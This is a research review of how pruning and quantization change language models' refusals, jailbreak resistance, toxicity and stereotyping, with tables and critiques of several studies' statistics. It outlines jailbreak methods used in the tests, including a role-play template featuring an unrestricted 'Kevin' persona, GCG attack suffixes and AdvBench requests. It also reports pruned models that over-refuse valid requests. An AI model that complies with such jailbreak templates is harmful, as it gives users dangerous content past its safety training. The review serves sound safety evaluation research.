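Nearly all the pruned models in these studies have half their weights set to zero, so the results cannot show whether refusals decline steadily from the first weights removed or hold up until some threshold. An average score can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of quantized models in which 5–13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong although accuracy fell by less than 2%.

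## Experiments on refusal and jailbreak resistance as sparsity rises

Zeroing 10–20% of a model's weights usually leaves its overall refusal rate about the same, although many individual answers change. At 50%, most models give harmful answers more often. One early study found that light pruning made a chatbot more resistant to jailbreaks, but the evidence comes mainly from a single model, and tests of newer models at similar sparsity show no such gain. Removing whole layers seems to reduce refusals at much lower sparsity than zeroing individual weights does.

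### The case for light pruning

The claim that pruning can improve safety goes back to Hasan and colleagues. They used Wanda to prune LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, without further training. They pruned only the attention layers, not the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2 7B's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only about 6% of the model's weights.

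The experiment used 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, drugs and dangerous practices, and other unlawful acts. Combining each task with ten jailbreak templates produced 2,250 prompts. Four templates used role-play, three were designed to divert the model's attention, and three claimed special privileges. One role-play template told the model to play "Kevin", a forum user with no restrictions. When this prompt asked for combinations of drugs, the dense LLaMA-2 Chat stayed in character and suggested several. The version with 20% sparsity started in character and then refused.

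A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the replies into refused, incomplete and correct. It matched the human labels on all 59 validation examples, though a judge with an error rate of up to about 5% could plausibly do the same on a sample that small. Incomplete answers counted as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model could not score as safer just because its text was garbled.

LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5 points across the five categories, or about 190 more refusals in 2,250 prompts. The gain peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than the dense version. Vicuna improved less than LLaMA-2 Chat, and Mistral, which rarely refused before pruning, did not improve.

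General capability barely changed. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's MMLU score fell from 48.3 to 47.5 and its GSM8K score from 19.7 to 18.2. Hasan and colleagues therefore doubt that the model refused more because it understood less. They suggest that light pruning acts as regularisation, making a model less dependent on quirks of its training data and better at handling unusual prompts. They support this with measurements of attention and perplexity.

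They also tried pruning only the MLPs, and pruning all the linear layers. At 20% sparsity, the attention-only version refused the most. But the MLPs of LLaMA-2 7B hold about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so the MLP-only version lost about twice as many weights as the attention-only version, and the version with all linear layers pruned lost about three times as many. Attention layers may be a better place to prune, or removing the fewest weights may have done the least harm. Comparing 20% sparsity in attention with 10% in the MLPs, which would remove about the same number of weights, would help to separate these explanations.

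The comparison between models has a similar problem. Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning helps only models that already have good safety training, which would explain why Mistral did not improve. But their perplexity results suggest that pruning hardly affected Mistral at all:

| Model | Dense perplexity | Perplexity at 20% sparsity | Increase | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | 6.943 | 7.158 | 3.1% | Largest gain |
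| Vicuna 1.3 | 6.902 | 7.086 | 2.7% | Smaller gain |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 5.938 | 5.941 | 0.05% | None |

The models that changed more overall also changed more in their refusals. Three models are too few to tell whether Mistral lacked the necessary safety training or the pruning was too light to matter.

### Tests with automated attacks and AdvBench

Hasan and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 Chat against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. GCG needs a lot of computation, so they used only ten requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They ran the search for 500 steps on each request and labelled the replies by hand.

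| Sparsity | Successful attacks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Dense | 4 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 4 |

They call the improvement at 30% sparsity statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Their p-values match a test that relies on the normal distribution and is unreliable with ten cases per group. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives about 0.09. A paired test is more suitable still, since all the models faced the same ten requests, and it gives 0.125. Neither figure accounts for testing four levels of sparsity, only one of which stood out. A simple correction raises the Fisher result to about 0.35.

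The two attacks also produced oddly different patterns. With the handwritten jailbreaks, resistance peaked at 20% sparsity and had fallen below the dense model's level by 30%. With GCG, it improved only at 30% and had returned to the dense model's level by 40%. The paper attributes the difference to GCG being a more efficient attack, which takes stronger regularisation to resist. Chance is a simpler explanation, and a test of ten requests is too small to rule it out.

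The other test put AdvBench requests into the ten jailbreak templates. LLaMA-2 Chat refused nearly all of them, which left little room for improvement. The dense model failed to refuse 21 of the 5,720 prompts, compared with 16 for the pruned version at 10% sparsity, 14 at 20% and 25 at 30%. The fall from 21 to 14 fits the claimed pattern, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten, even if the prompts were independent.

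The case for light pruning therefore rests mostly on the 2,250 handwritten jailbreaks. An increase of 8.5 points would be too large to be noise if the prompts were independent, but they reuse the same ten templates. If most of the gain came from two or three templates, it might disappear with different ones.

A convincing replication would need new templates, recent models, and several random calibration samples. Hong and colleagues found that the calibration sample alone could move some scores by several points. Most importantly, the replication would test harmless requests in the same templates. Hasan and colleagues did not, so their pruned model may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or may have started refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak.

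### Newer models at 20% and 50% sparsity

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, provide a useful check, although their main subject is a different security problem. As a baseline, they pruned ordinary instruction-trained models from several developers and gave each version 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1-mini graded the replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a harmful answer. These are the percentages of requests that got one:

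| Model | Dense | Wanda 20% | SparseGPT 20% | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 50% | Wanda 2:4 | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 21.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 29.3 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
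| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 70.0 | 62.3 |

At 20% sparsity, no result differed from the dense model's by more than 1.7 points (five requests out of 300), including with magnitude pruning. Small improvements were about as common as small declines. Gemma's score was already zero and could not improve. Mistral did not improve either, though it had plenty of room to.

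At 50% sparsity, harmful answers more than doubled for Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and roughly doubled for Llama-3.1-8B. The 2:4 pattern did more damage in nearly every case, as it did to refusals in von Rad and colleagues' tests. Incoherent text is unlikely to explain these increases, because the judge was instructed to give the top two grades only to replies with clearly prohibited content.

Pruning affected the two larger Qwen models less. Unstructured pruning to 50% changed their rates by less than 3 points, and only Wanda in the 2:4 pattern raised the 14-billion-weight model's rate substantially. These results cover a single model family, but they suggest that results from 7-billion-weight models overstate the risk for larger ones.

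Refusals of harmless questions also became slightly more common in the 2:4 models. With Wanda, they rose from 0.4% to 4.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.5% to 6.9% for OLMo-2-7B. These models therefore seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than simply more willing to answer everything.

By contrast, magnitude pruning at 50% reduced harmful answers for some models, from 43.7% to 33.3% for Mistral, from 7.3% to 4.7% for Llama and from 7.7% to 5.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen's average over five capability tests fell from 71 to 25, and both Qwen and Llama scored zero on GSM8K. These two models gave fewer harmful answers because they gave fewer useful answers of any kind.

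### Jailbreaks at 50% sparsity

The 300 requests did not include handwritten jailbreak templates, so these results do not directly contradict the gain in LLaMA-2 Chat. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a closer comparison because it tests the same chatbot with attack suffixes, though at 50% sparsity. It uses 100 AdvBench requests and scores the replies by keyword matching.

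| Version | Plain requests | With attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B, dense | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3 Instruct 8B, dense | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 1% | 4% |

The 16% for the dense Llama-2 Chat is high partly because the plain requests lacked the markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends.

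Pruning with Wanda hardly changed refusal of plain requests, but it made the jailbreak suffixes work much more often. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of this loss of safety. Including refusals in the calibration data prevented much of the loss, as one would expect from how Wanda scores weights. But those refusals were responses to other AdvBench requests, so the benefit may be smaller for different kinds of harmful requests.

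In one experiment, magnitude pruning raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 16% to 60%, but at the same sparsity it reduced harmful answers in several of the models that Egashira and colleagues tested. The models differ, but scoring probably explains much of the discrepancy. The first experiment used keyword matching, which counts a useless reply as a successful attack, while Egashira and colleagues used a GPT-4.1-mini judge to check for harmful content.

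### Individual refusals lost and gained

A stable refusal rate can hide many changes in individual answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, used magnitude pruning to zero 10% or 20% of the weights in six models and tested each on the same 100 harmful prompts. They report how many prompts switched between refusal and compliance, and how many of the dense model's refusals disappeared. All the rates are whole percentages, so both appear to be shares of the full 100 prompts. Subtracting one from the other then gives the number of new refusals:

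| Model | Lost at 10% | New at 10% | Lost at 20% | New at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

At 20% sparsity, the six models together lost 44 refusals and gained 40. No model's total number of refusals changed by more than 5, and at 10% sparsity none had a net loss. Light pruning seems to have changed which borderline prompts the models refused without much changing how often they refused. Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens safety, but they focus on the lost refusals.

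The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause these switches. However, some switches may mean only that a warning appeared or disappeared. The keyword list includes "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so an answer that helps with the request but adds a warning counts as a refusal.

The lost refusals still matter to a developer who needs a model to refuse particular requests, because pruning may stop it from refusing some of them even if its overall refusal rate stays the same. The risk was greatest in two of the smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, where more than a fifth of the answers switched at 20% sparsity. But Gemma-2-2B is also small and was the most stable of the six models, so size is not the only factor.

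### Removing whole layers

Dhoka and colleagues found a much larger effect from depth pruning in four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed the layers that changed their inputs least: two of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models refused 66–97% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest before pruning and 29–51% after it. Every model's refusal rate therefore fell by at least 15 points, and the highest fell by at least 46.

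Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a fall of this size. A researcher checked the keyword program against 240 replies from dense, pruned and healed models, without knowing which model had written each reply or how the program had classified it. Of the replies the program marked as refusals, 94% were refusals, and it found 88% of all the refusals in the sample. The program therefore undercounts refusals slightly, but by far less than the fall reported here.

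The experiment shows that the pruned models stopped declining many unsafe prompts, but it is less clear how dangerous they became. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the replies to those prompts contained anything harmful. The same pruning also badly damaged other abilities, leaving the models with only 20–66% of their original scores for following instructions and at most 7% for mathematics. Some of the replies that were not refusals may therefore have been incoherent.

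Llama-3.2-1B was also used in the tests of light magnitude pruning, so the two methods can be roughly compared. Zeroing 20% of its weights reduced its refusals by a net 4 in 100 prompts, while removing an eighth of its layers reduced its refusal rate by at least 15 percentage points. The prompts were different, but both studies used keyword matching. The pruning method therefore seems to matter as much as the amount removed.

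In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with another form of structured pruning, which chooses what to remove separately for each batch of prompts. Removing 15% of the input channels in selected layers of Llama-2 Chat changed about 30% of the model's decisions on whether to refuse.

### Refusals after healing

Healing can bring refusals back, but only if the training data includes them. Dhoka and colleagues trained their pruned models on answers written by the dense versions, using about a million tokens from six sets of examples. One set mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. They compared three ways to divide the tokens: equal shares, shares in proportion to the damage in each area, and a plan based on short trial runs. Some of the refusal rates below are worked out from their published summary scores, so they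 may be off by a point or two:

| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dense | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, healed with equal shares | 99% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, healed in proportion to damage | 68% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, healed by plan | 50% | 6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, healed with equal shares | 75% | 21% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, healed by plan | 43% | 8% |

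With equal token shares, Qwen learned to refuse unsafe prompts again, but it also learned the dense model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. After more than four times as much training, it still refused 52% of harmless prompts. The plan for Qwen allotted no tokens to the safety examples. The resulting model answered nearly all the harmless prompts but refused only half of the unsafe ones, about the same as the best of the four pruned models before healing.

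When over-refusal fell, refusal of unsafe prompts often fell too. But on OLMo-2-1B, the choice of mixture made little difference to either rate. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting both rates because the summary score can hide this trade-off.

### Pruned models that refuse too much

Heavy pruning can also make a model refuse nearly everything. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn spoken-style requests such as "dim the bedroom light to 50" into commands for household devices. The model should reply with an error message if a request involves a device or setting that does not exist. They pruned three ordinary Qwen models by 10–50%. They also removed 10–90% of the experts from a fourth model, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token.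 They then fine-tuned all the pruned models on about 50,000 smart-home examples.

Light pruning did little harm. At 10%, seven of the eight combinations of ordinary model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% in accuracy. The ordinary models then declined sharply at higher levels, while the mixture-of-experts model lost only about 0.4% even with 70% of its experts removed. The results for Qwen3-4B at 50% show how they failed:

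| Version of Qwen3-4B | Valid commands refused | Impossible requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7% | Not given here |
| Half the layers removed | 56.2% | 86.8% |
| Half the width removed | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The last model would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only impossible requests, even though it rejected four out of five valid commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is much easier than producing a correct command, which requires the right device, action and value. A damaged model may therefore refuse when it cannot work out these details.

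The training examples probably encouraged this. Impossible requests make up about 40% of the main public test set, and the correct answer to all of them is the same error message. If the training set has a similar mix, that message would be its most common answer. A model that could no longer match requests to devices could still learn to repeat it.

These refusals have nothing to do with ethics, so they are not evidence about safety training. But they show that a high refusal rate can be a sign of damage, a possibility Hasan and colleagues did not fully exclude. Their model still did well on general tests, so a collapse of this kind is unlikely, but those tests would not have detected a milder tendency to refuse odd-looking prompts.

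### Why the results differ

The amount of pruning explains more of the disagreement between studies than anything else. Egashira and colleagues changed only the pruning, keeping the models, requests and judge the same, and found little effect at 20% sparsity and clear harm at 50% in several models. The 20% setting that helped LLaMA-2 Chat was lighter still, since it affected only the attention layers, so a gain there is compatible with harm at 50%. It is still unclear whether that gain is real.

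The pattern of pruning also affects safety. The 2:4 models have the same number of zeros as the 50% unstructured models but usually gave more harmful answers, and removing a few whole layers did more damage than zeroing a similar share of weights scattered across the model. It is still unclear whether attention layers are safer to prune than MLPs, because the only direct comparison removed different numbers of weights.

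Another guess is that the effect of pruning depends on how safe the model was beforehand. Gemma, OLMo and Llama-3.1 were all fairly safe before pruning, and 20% sparsity did not noticeably improve any of them, though they had little room to improve on plain requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some support. It reports that removing weights chosen for their role in harmful answers raised refusals in models with safety training and lowered them in models without it. Wanda does not choose weights that way, so the same may not hold for ordinary pruning.

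The newer tests could have found no gain at 20% because they used direct requests, while LLaMA-2 Chat improved on requests hidden in role-play and similar templates. Light pruning might weaken a model's tendency to follow such templates without affecting how it handles direct requests. The suffix results at 50% show that resistance to direct requests and resistance to jailbreaks can change by very different amounts, but there pruning made the jailbreaks work better.

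## Experiments on toxicity and social bias

Pruning to 50% sparsity makes some models much more likely to give stereotyped answers and leaves others almost unchanged. Toxicity scores can rise or fall, and the largest falls come from models too damaged to write normally. Many individual answers can change, and some groups can fare worse, while the overall bias score stays about the same.

### What the tests measure

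In a toxicity test, a model continues a prompt, often a hostile one, and a classifier scores the continuation. ToxiGen, for example, contains prompts about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. A similar test, HolisticBiasR, measures how often the continuation shows negative regard, meaning a lack of respect for the group.

Sentence-pair tests such as CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities that a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a matching one that reverses the stereotype. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time, but so would a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart.

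BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, often asks questions that can't be answered from the text provided. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a car on Uber, and the model is asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and the correct answer, that there is not enough information to tell. A model that names the grandfather is relying on a stereotype, although one that guesses at random will also pick him a third of the time.

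These tests all measure what a model says about people. A model can also work worse for some people without writing anything offensive, for instance by handling their dialect less well. Measuring that requires comparing the model's performance on text from different groups.

### Early studies of compressed models

Concern about compression and fairness began with image classifiers. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal credit Hooker and colleagues with showing in 2020 that compression consistently widened differences in how classifiers treated underrepresented groups.

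Early results for language models were mixed. In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) tested distillation and pruning on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that distillation consistently reduced toxicity and bias. They suggested that compression acts as regularisation, the same explanation that Hasan and colleagues later gave for better jailbreak resistance.

In 2023 two groups studied BERT and RoBERTa, older models that mainly classify text. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gonçalves and Strubell found that distillation reduced both bias and performance, and that quantization offered a better trade-off. Ramesh and colleagues found that compression, particularly pruning, generally made fairness worse, according to Rath and Maliakkal. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large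 Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) describes Ramesh and colleagues' quantization results as mixed. BERT and RoBERTa differ too much from modern chatbots for these results to settle the question.

### Toxicity in pruned Llama 2 models

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested newer models and looked closely at differences between groups. They used Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Tülu 2, which is Llama 2 after further training on example conversations. They pruned each model with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, a rule that adds gradients to Wanda's score. Sparsity ranged from 10% to 60%, and they also made versions in the 2:4 pattern and the looser 4:8 pattern. Including three quantized versions of each model, they tested 144 models.

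These are the average shares of toxic continuations on ToxiGen for Llama 2 13B:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | GBLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

The published toxicity figure for the dense model, 9.4%, looks too high. The 8-bit version predicts text almost exactly as well as the dense model but scores 7.4%, and every version at 10% sparsity scores below 8.5%. If the true baseline is about 8%, SparseGPT and Wanda increased toxicity by roughly a quarter to a half at 50% sparsity.

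Magnitude pruning at 60% sparsity appears to have made the model much safer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to broken English, which classifiers tend to mark as harmless, and describe such output as "not even language". That description may be too strong for this model, which had a perplexity of 11.8 on Wikipedia text. A classifier also judged 80% of its answers to another set of questions informative, although those prompts included worked examples. The model could evidently still write sentences in some settings, so part of the fall in toxicity may have another cause.

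### Pruning and the effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning had already removed nearly all the toxicity that ToxiGen detects. The dense Tülu 2 13B gave toxic continuations 0.14% of the time, and no pruned version exceeded 0.8%. HolisticBiasR tells a different story. Averaging its twelve categories equally gives these rates of negative regard:

| Version | Llama 2 13B | Tülu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 25.1% | 3.0% |
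| Wanda, 50% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| Magnitude, 60% | 0.4% | 17.6% |

Pruning lowered the rate in the base model and raised it in the fine-tuned model, Tülu 2. With Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, the two models had almost the same rate, so fine-tuning no longer gave a benefit on this test. Researchers who studied only base models would have concluded that pruning makes models more respectful. Some of the increase in Tülu 2 could still come from the classifier misreading poor text, but that is not an obvious explanation, because broken English lowered the base model's score.

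Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of pruning and fine-tuning matters. They pruned Llama 2 7B to 50% sparsity, then fine-tuned it on 326,000 examples, and compared the results with fine-tuning before pruning. Pruning first gave much better conversations, with MT-Bench scores of 5.0–5.3 compared with 2.1–4.1. The unpruned model scored 5.9.

The models fine-tuned last were usually less toxic but showed more stereotyping. On the ethnicity questions in UnQover, a test that resembles BBQ, their average bias score was 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the models pruned last and 0.42 for the dense model. Xu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself strengthens stereotypes. But the models pruned last were also less capable, and a model that answers erratically may show less consistent bias. Two of the eight models fine-tuned last have identical results on every toxicity and bias test,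 so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### A wider gap between dialects

To measure unequal service, Xu and colleagues compared perplexity on two sets of tweets, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English. These are the results for Tülu 2 13B after magnitude pruning:

| Sparsity | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 31.5 | 21.5 | 1.47 |
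| 10% | 31.5 | 21.6 | 1.46 |
| 40% | 35.0 | 23.5 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 27.8 | 1.52 |
| 60% | 73.7 | 43.5 | 1.69 |

The ratio is a natural way to compare them because its logarithm is the difference in average prediction error per token. That difference grew from 0.38 at 10% sparsity to 0.53 at 60%, with most of the increase in the last step.

The effect was larger in the smaller base model and appeared at lower sparsity. At 40% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised the ratio for Llama 2 7B from 1.47 to 1.89, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 5.5 to 7.9. At 50%, the ratio reached 3.1.

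Pruning made both dialects harder for the model to predict, but the other pruning rules did not widen the relative gap between them. At 60% sparsity, Tülu 2 13B had a ratio of 1.43 with Wanda and 1.46 with SparseGPT. Only magnitude pruning did disproportionate damage to African American English, and this is less worrying in practice because Wanda and SparseGPT are far more common choices for large models.

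The gap between dialects in the dense model is at least as important. After Wanda removed half of Tülu 2 13B's weights, the model still predicted white-aligned tweets better (perplexity 24.6) than the full model predicted tweets in African American English (31.5). Xu and colleagues conclude that speakers of white-aligned English can get better service at half the price. This goes beyond the evidence, because the tweets differ in subject and spelling as well as dialect, and perplexity does not measure whether a model gives useful answers. Changes in the ratio between the two groups' perplexities are more informative than its starting value because the tweets stay the same.

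### Stereotyped answers at acceptable perplexity

More recently, Rath and Maliakkal pruned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B v0.3 and Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights, choosing them at random, by magnitude or with Wanda. Each version answered each of 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. The questions covered age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status.

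Random pruning wrecked the models almost immediately. At 30% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity exceeded 41,000 and its answers were no better than guesses. Wanda gave far more varied results:

| Model | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, 50% | Perplexity, 70% | Stereotyped answers, dense | Stereotyped answers, 50% | Stereotyped answers, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 | 13.1 | 67.7 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
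| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Mistral at 50% sparsity is the most worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which most developers would accept, but it gave stereotyped answers almost twice as often. The increase appeared in all five categories, including race, where the share of stereotyped answers rose from 18% to 43%.

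Rath and Maliakkal use the name "Smart Pruning Paradox" for this pattern, in which the pruning rule that best preserves perplexity amplifies bias the most. They suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that matter for ordinary text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. However, the other two models do not fit the pattern at 50% sparsity. Wanda left their stereotyping essentially unchanged, while magnitude pruning raised Phi's share of stereotyped answers to about a third. The result from one model out of three shows that a large change in bias may not show up in perplexity, but it does not establish that rules that preserve perplexity better generally make bias worse.

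The statistical tests don't settle the question either. Of 180 comparisons with the dense models, 141 showed a significant change, but a third of the 180 involved random pruning, which nobody would use in a product.

Unstructured pruning again did not reduce file sizes or make the models run faster on Apple computers.

### Guessing at 70% sparsity

At 70% sparsity all three models gave many more stereotyped answers than before. Rath and Maliakkal argue that the models had become less able to recognise uncertainty and fell back on associations from their training data. They also report how often each model answered "unknown". Subtracting both shares from 100% gives the share of answers that went against the stereotype:

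| Version | Stereotyped | "Unknown" | Against the stereotype | Stereotyped share of answers naming someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 6.5% | 92.9% | 0.6% | 92% |
| Gemma, Wanda 70% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.1% | 50% |
| Mistral, dense | 28.2% | 60.5% | 11.3% | 71% |
| Mistral, Wanda 70% | 40.5% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 55% |
| Phi, dense | 14.9% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 74% |
| Phi, Wanda 70% | 38.1% | 27.0% | 34.9% | 52% |

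Gemma's answers were split evenly three ways, as random guesses would be. When the pruned models named someone, they followed the stereotype only slightly more than half the time, much less often than the dense models did. Heavy pruning therefore made the models less cautious but also less consistently biased. They would still make unfounded claims about people, which is a different but still harmful failure.

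The paper reports that Mistral's "unknown" answers declined steadily as sparsity rose, so their share at 50% sparsity should have been at least the 26.5% seen at 70%. In that case, at least 71% of the answers that named someone at 50% sparsity followed the stereotype, about the same as in the dense model or higher, so the model was not simply guessing.

One of the paper's headline figures could result from guessing, without any new prejudice. Among questions for which the dense model never gave a stereotyped answer, 47–59% drew at least one from the models pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda. A model that guessed at random among three answers, independently on each of five tries, would give at least one stereotyped answer on $1-(2/3)^5$, or about 87%, of questions. If it repeated its first guess every time, the figure would be 33%. The reported range lies between these two values.

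Rath and Maliakkal point out that the models pruned with Wanda still produced answers that their program could read, but this is weak evidence that the models understood the questions. The program accepted the first valid letter it found, and it could read 58% of Gemma's answers even after random pruning to 70% had destroyed the model.

### Answers that flip while totals barely move

Compression can change a model's individual answers without changing its average score, as Li and colleagues found with refusals. Hua and colleagues studied this in 50 quantized versions of ten models, using 13 bias tests and 5.1 million responses, and compared each response with the original model's response to the same prompt. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% flipped on a test of longer conversations.

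The 21% figure may be too high, because Hua and colleagues used a safety classifier to judge free-form replies, and on some of their tests only 40–55% of the changes it detected were real. The BBQ figure does not have this problem, because models choose their answers from a fixed list.

Flips happened mostly where the dense model was already unsure. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalised entropy:

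$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of probability on answer $k$ out of $K$ options. A model that splits its probability 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 has an entropy of almost 1, and a small rounding error can change its top answer. With a split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.1 and the same error does not change the answer. On BBQ, 21% of answers with entropy above 0.66 flipped. On most tests, fewer than 2% of answers with entropy below 0.33 flipped.

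When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the flips. They caution that the extra training may have changed other things too. 8-bit models changed their behaviour far less often than 4-bit ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Quantization made biased answers less common for some groups and more common for others. Across quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. Over all the models, the changes were only −1.1 and +1.6 points. Xu and colleagues had found that pruning also affects groups unevenly, since another 10% of sparsity could noticeably change the bias against one group while the total stayed stable.

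Rath and Maliakkal compare their 47–59% with the 21% for quantization and conclude that pruning is a categorically greater risk. The comparison is unfair to pruning because their models had 70% of their weights removed, and because they counted a question if any of five randomly sampled answers was stereotyped, while Hua and colleagues compared single answers without random sampling. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, the figures were 1.3% for Gemma, 7.9% for Phi and 41% for Mistral, so only Mistral's result still supports the concern.

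The two studies also measured different kinds of change on BBQ. The models that Hua and colleagues tested gave almost no probability to "unknown", so most of their flips were probably from one person to another. The dense models in the pruning study answered "unknown" 61–93% of the time, so they had many more of those answers to lose. The studies used different models and also scored answers differently. One compared the probabilities of complete answers, and the other had the model write a letter.

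### When compression lowers the scores

Several studies have found that compression reduces measured toxicity or bias, but often for reasons other than the model becoming less toxic or biased. Marcuzzi and colleagues quantized four models and found that their preference for stereotyped sentences often moved slightly towards 50%, the ideal score. But the models also assigned lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence, so they had become less certain rather than less biased. When the same models had to write an answer, stereotyping tended to increase. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ.

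Non-answers can have a similar effect. Quantized models failed to answer more often, which improves their score on any test that counts a non-answer as neutral. This happened with the forced-choice part of von Rad and colleagues' fairness score. Marcuzzi and colleagues removed empty replies and refusals before scoring, which prevents the most obvious version of this error.

In one of the toxicity tests, the prompts told models to write toxic text about a group. Qwen2.5-14B did so 56.5% of the time before compression and 25.6% of the time after 4-bit GPTQ compression. Its MMLU score fell by only half a point, so a general loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause, but the model may have become worse at following this particular instruction. Shorter replies did not account for the overall drop in toxicity. 4-bit AWQ reduced toxicity by only 6 points, so the effect depends on the method as well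 as the amount of compression.

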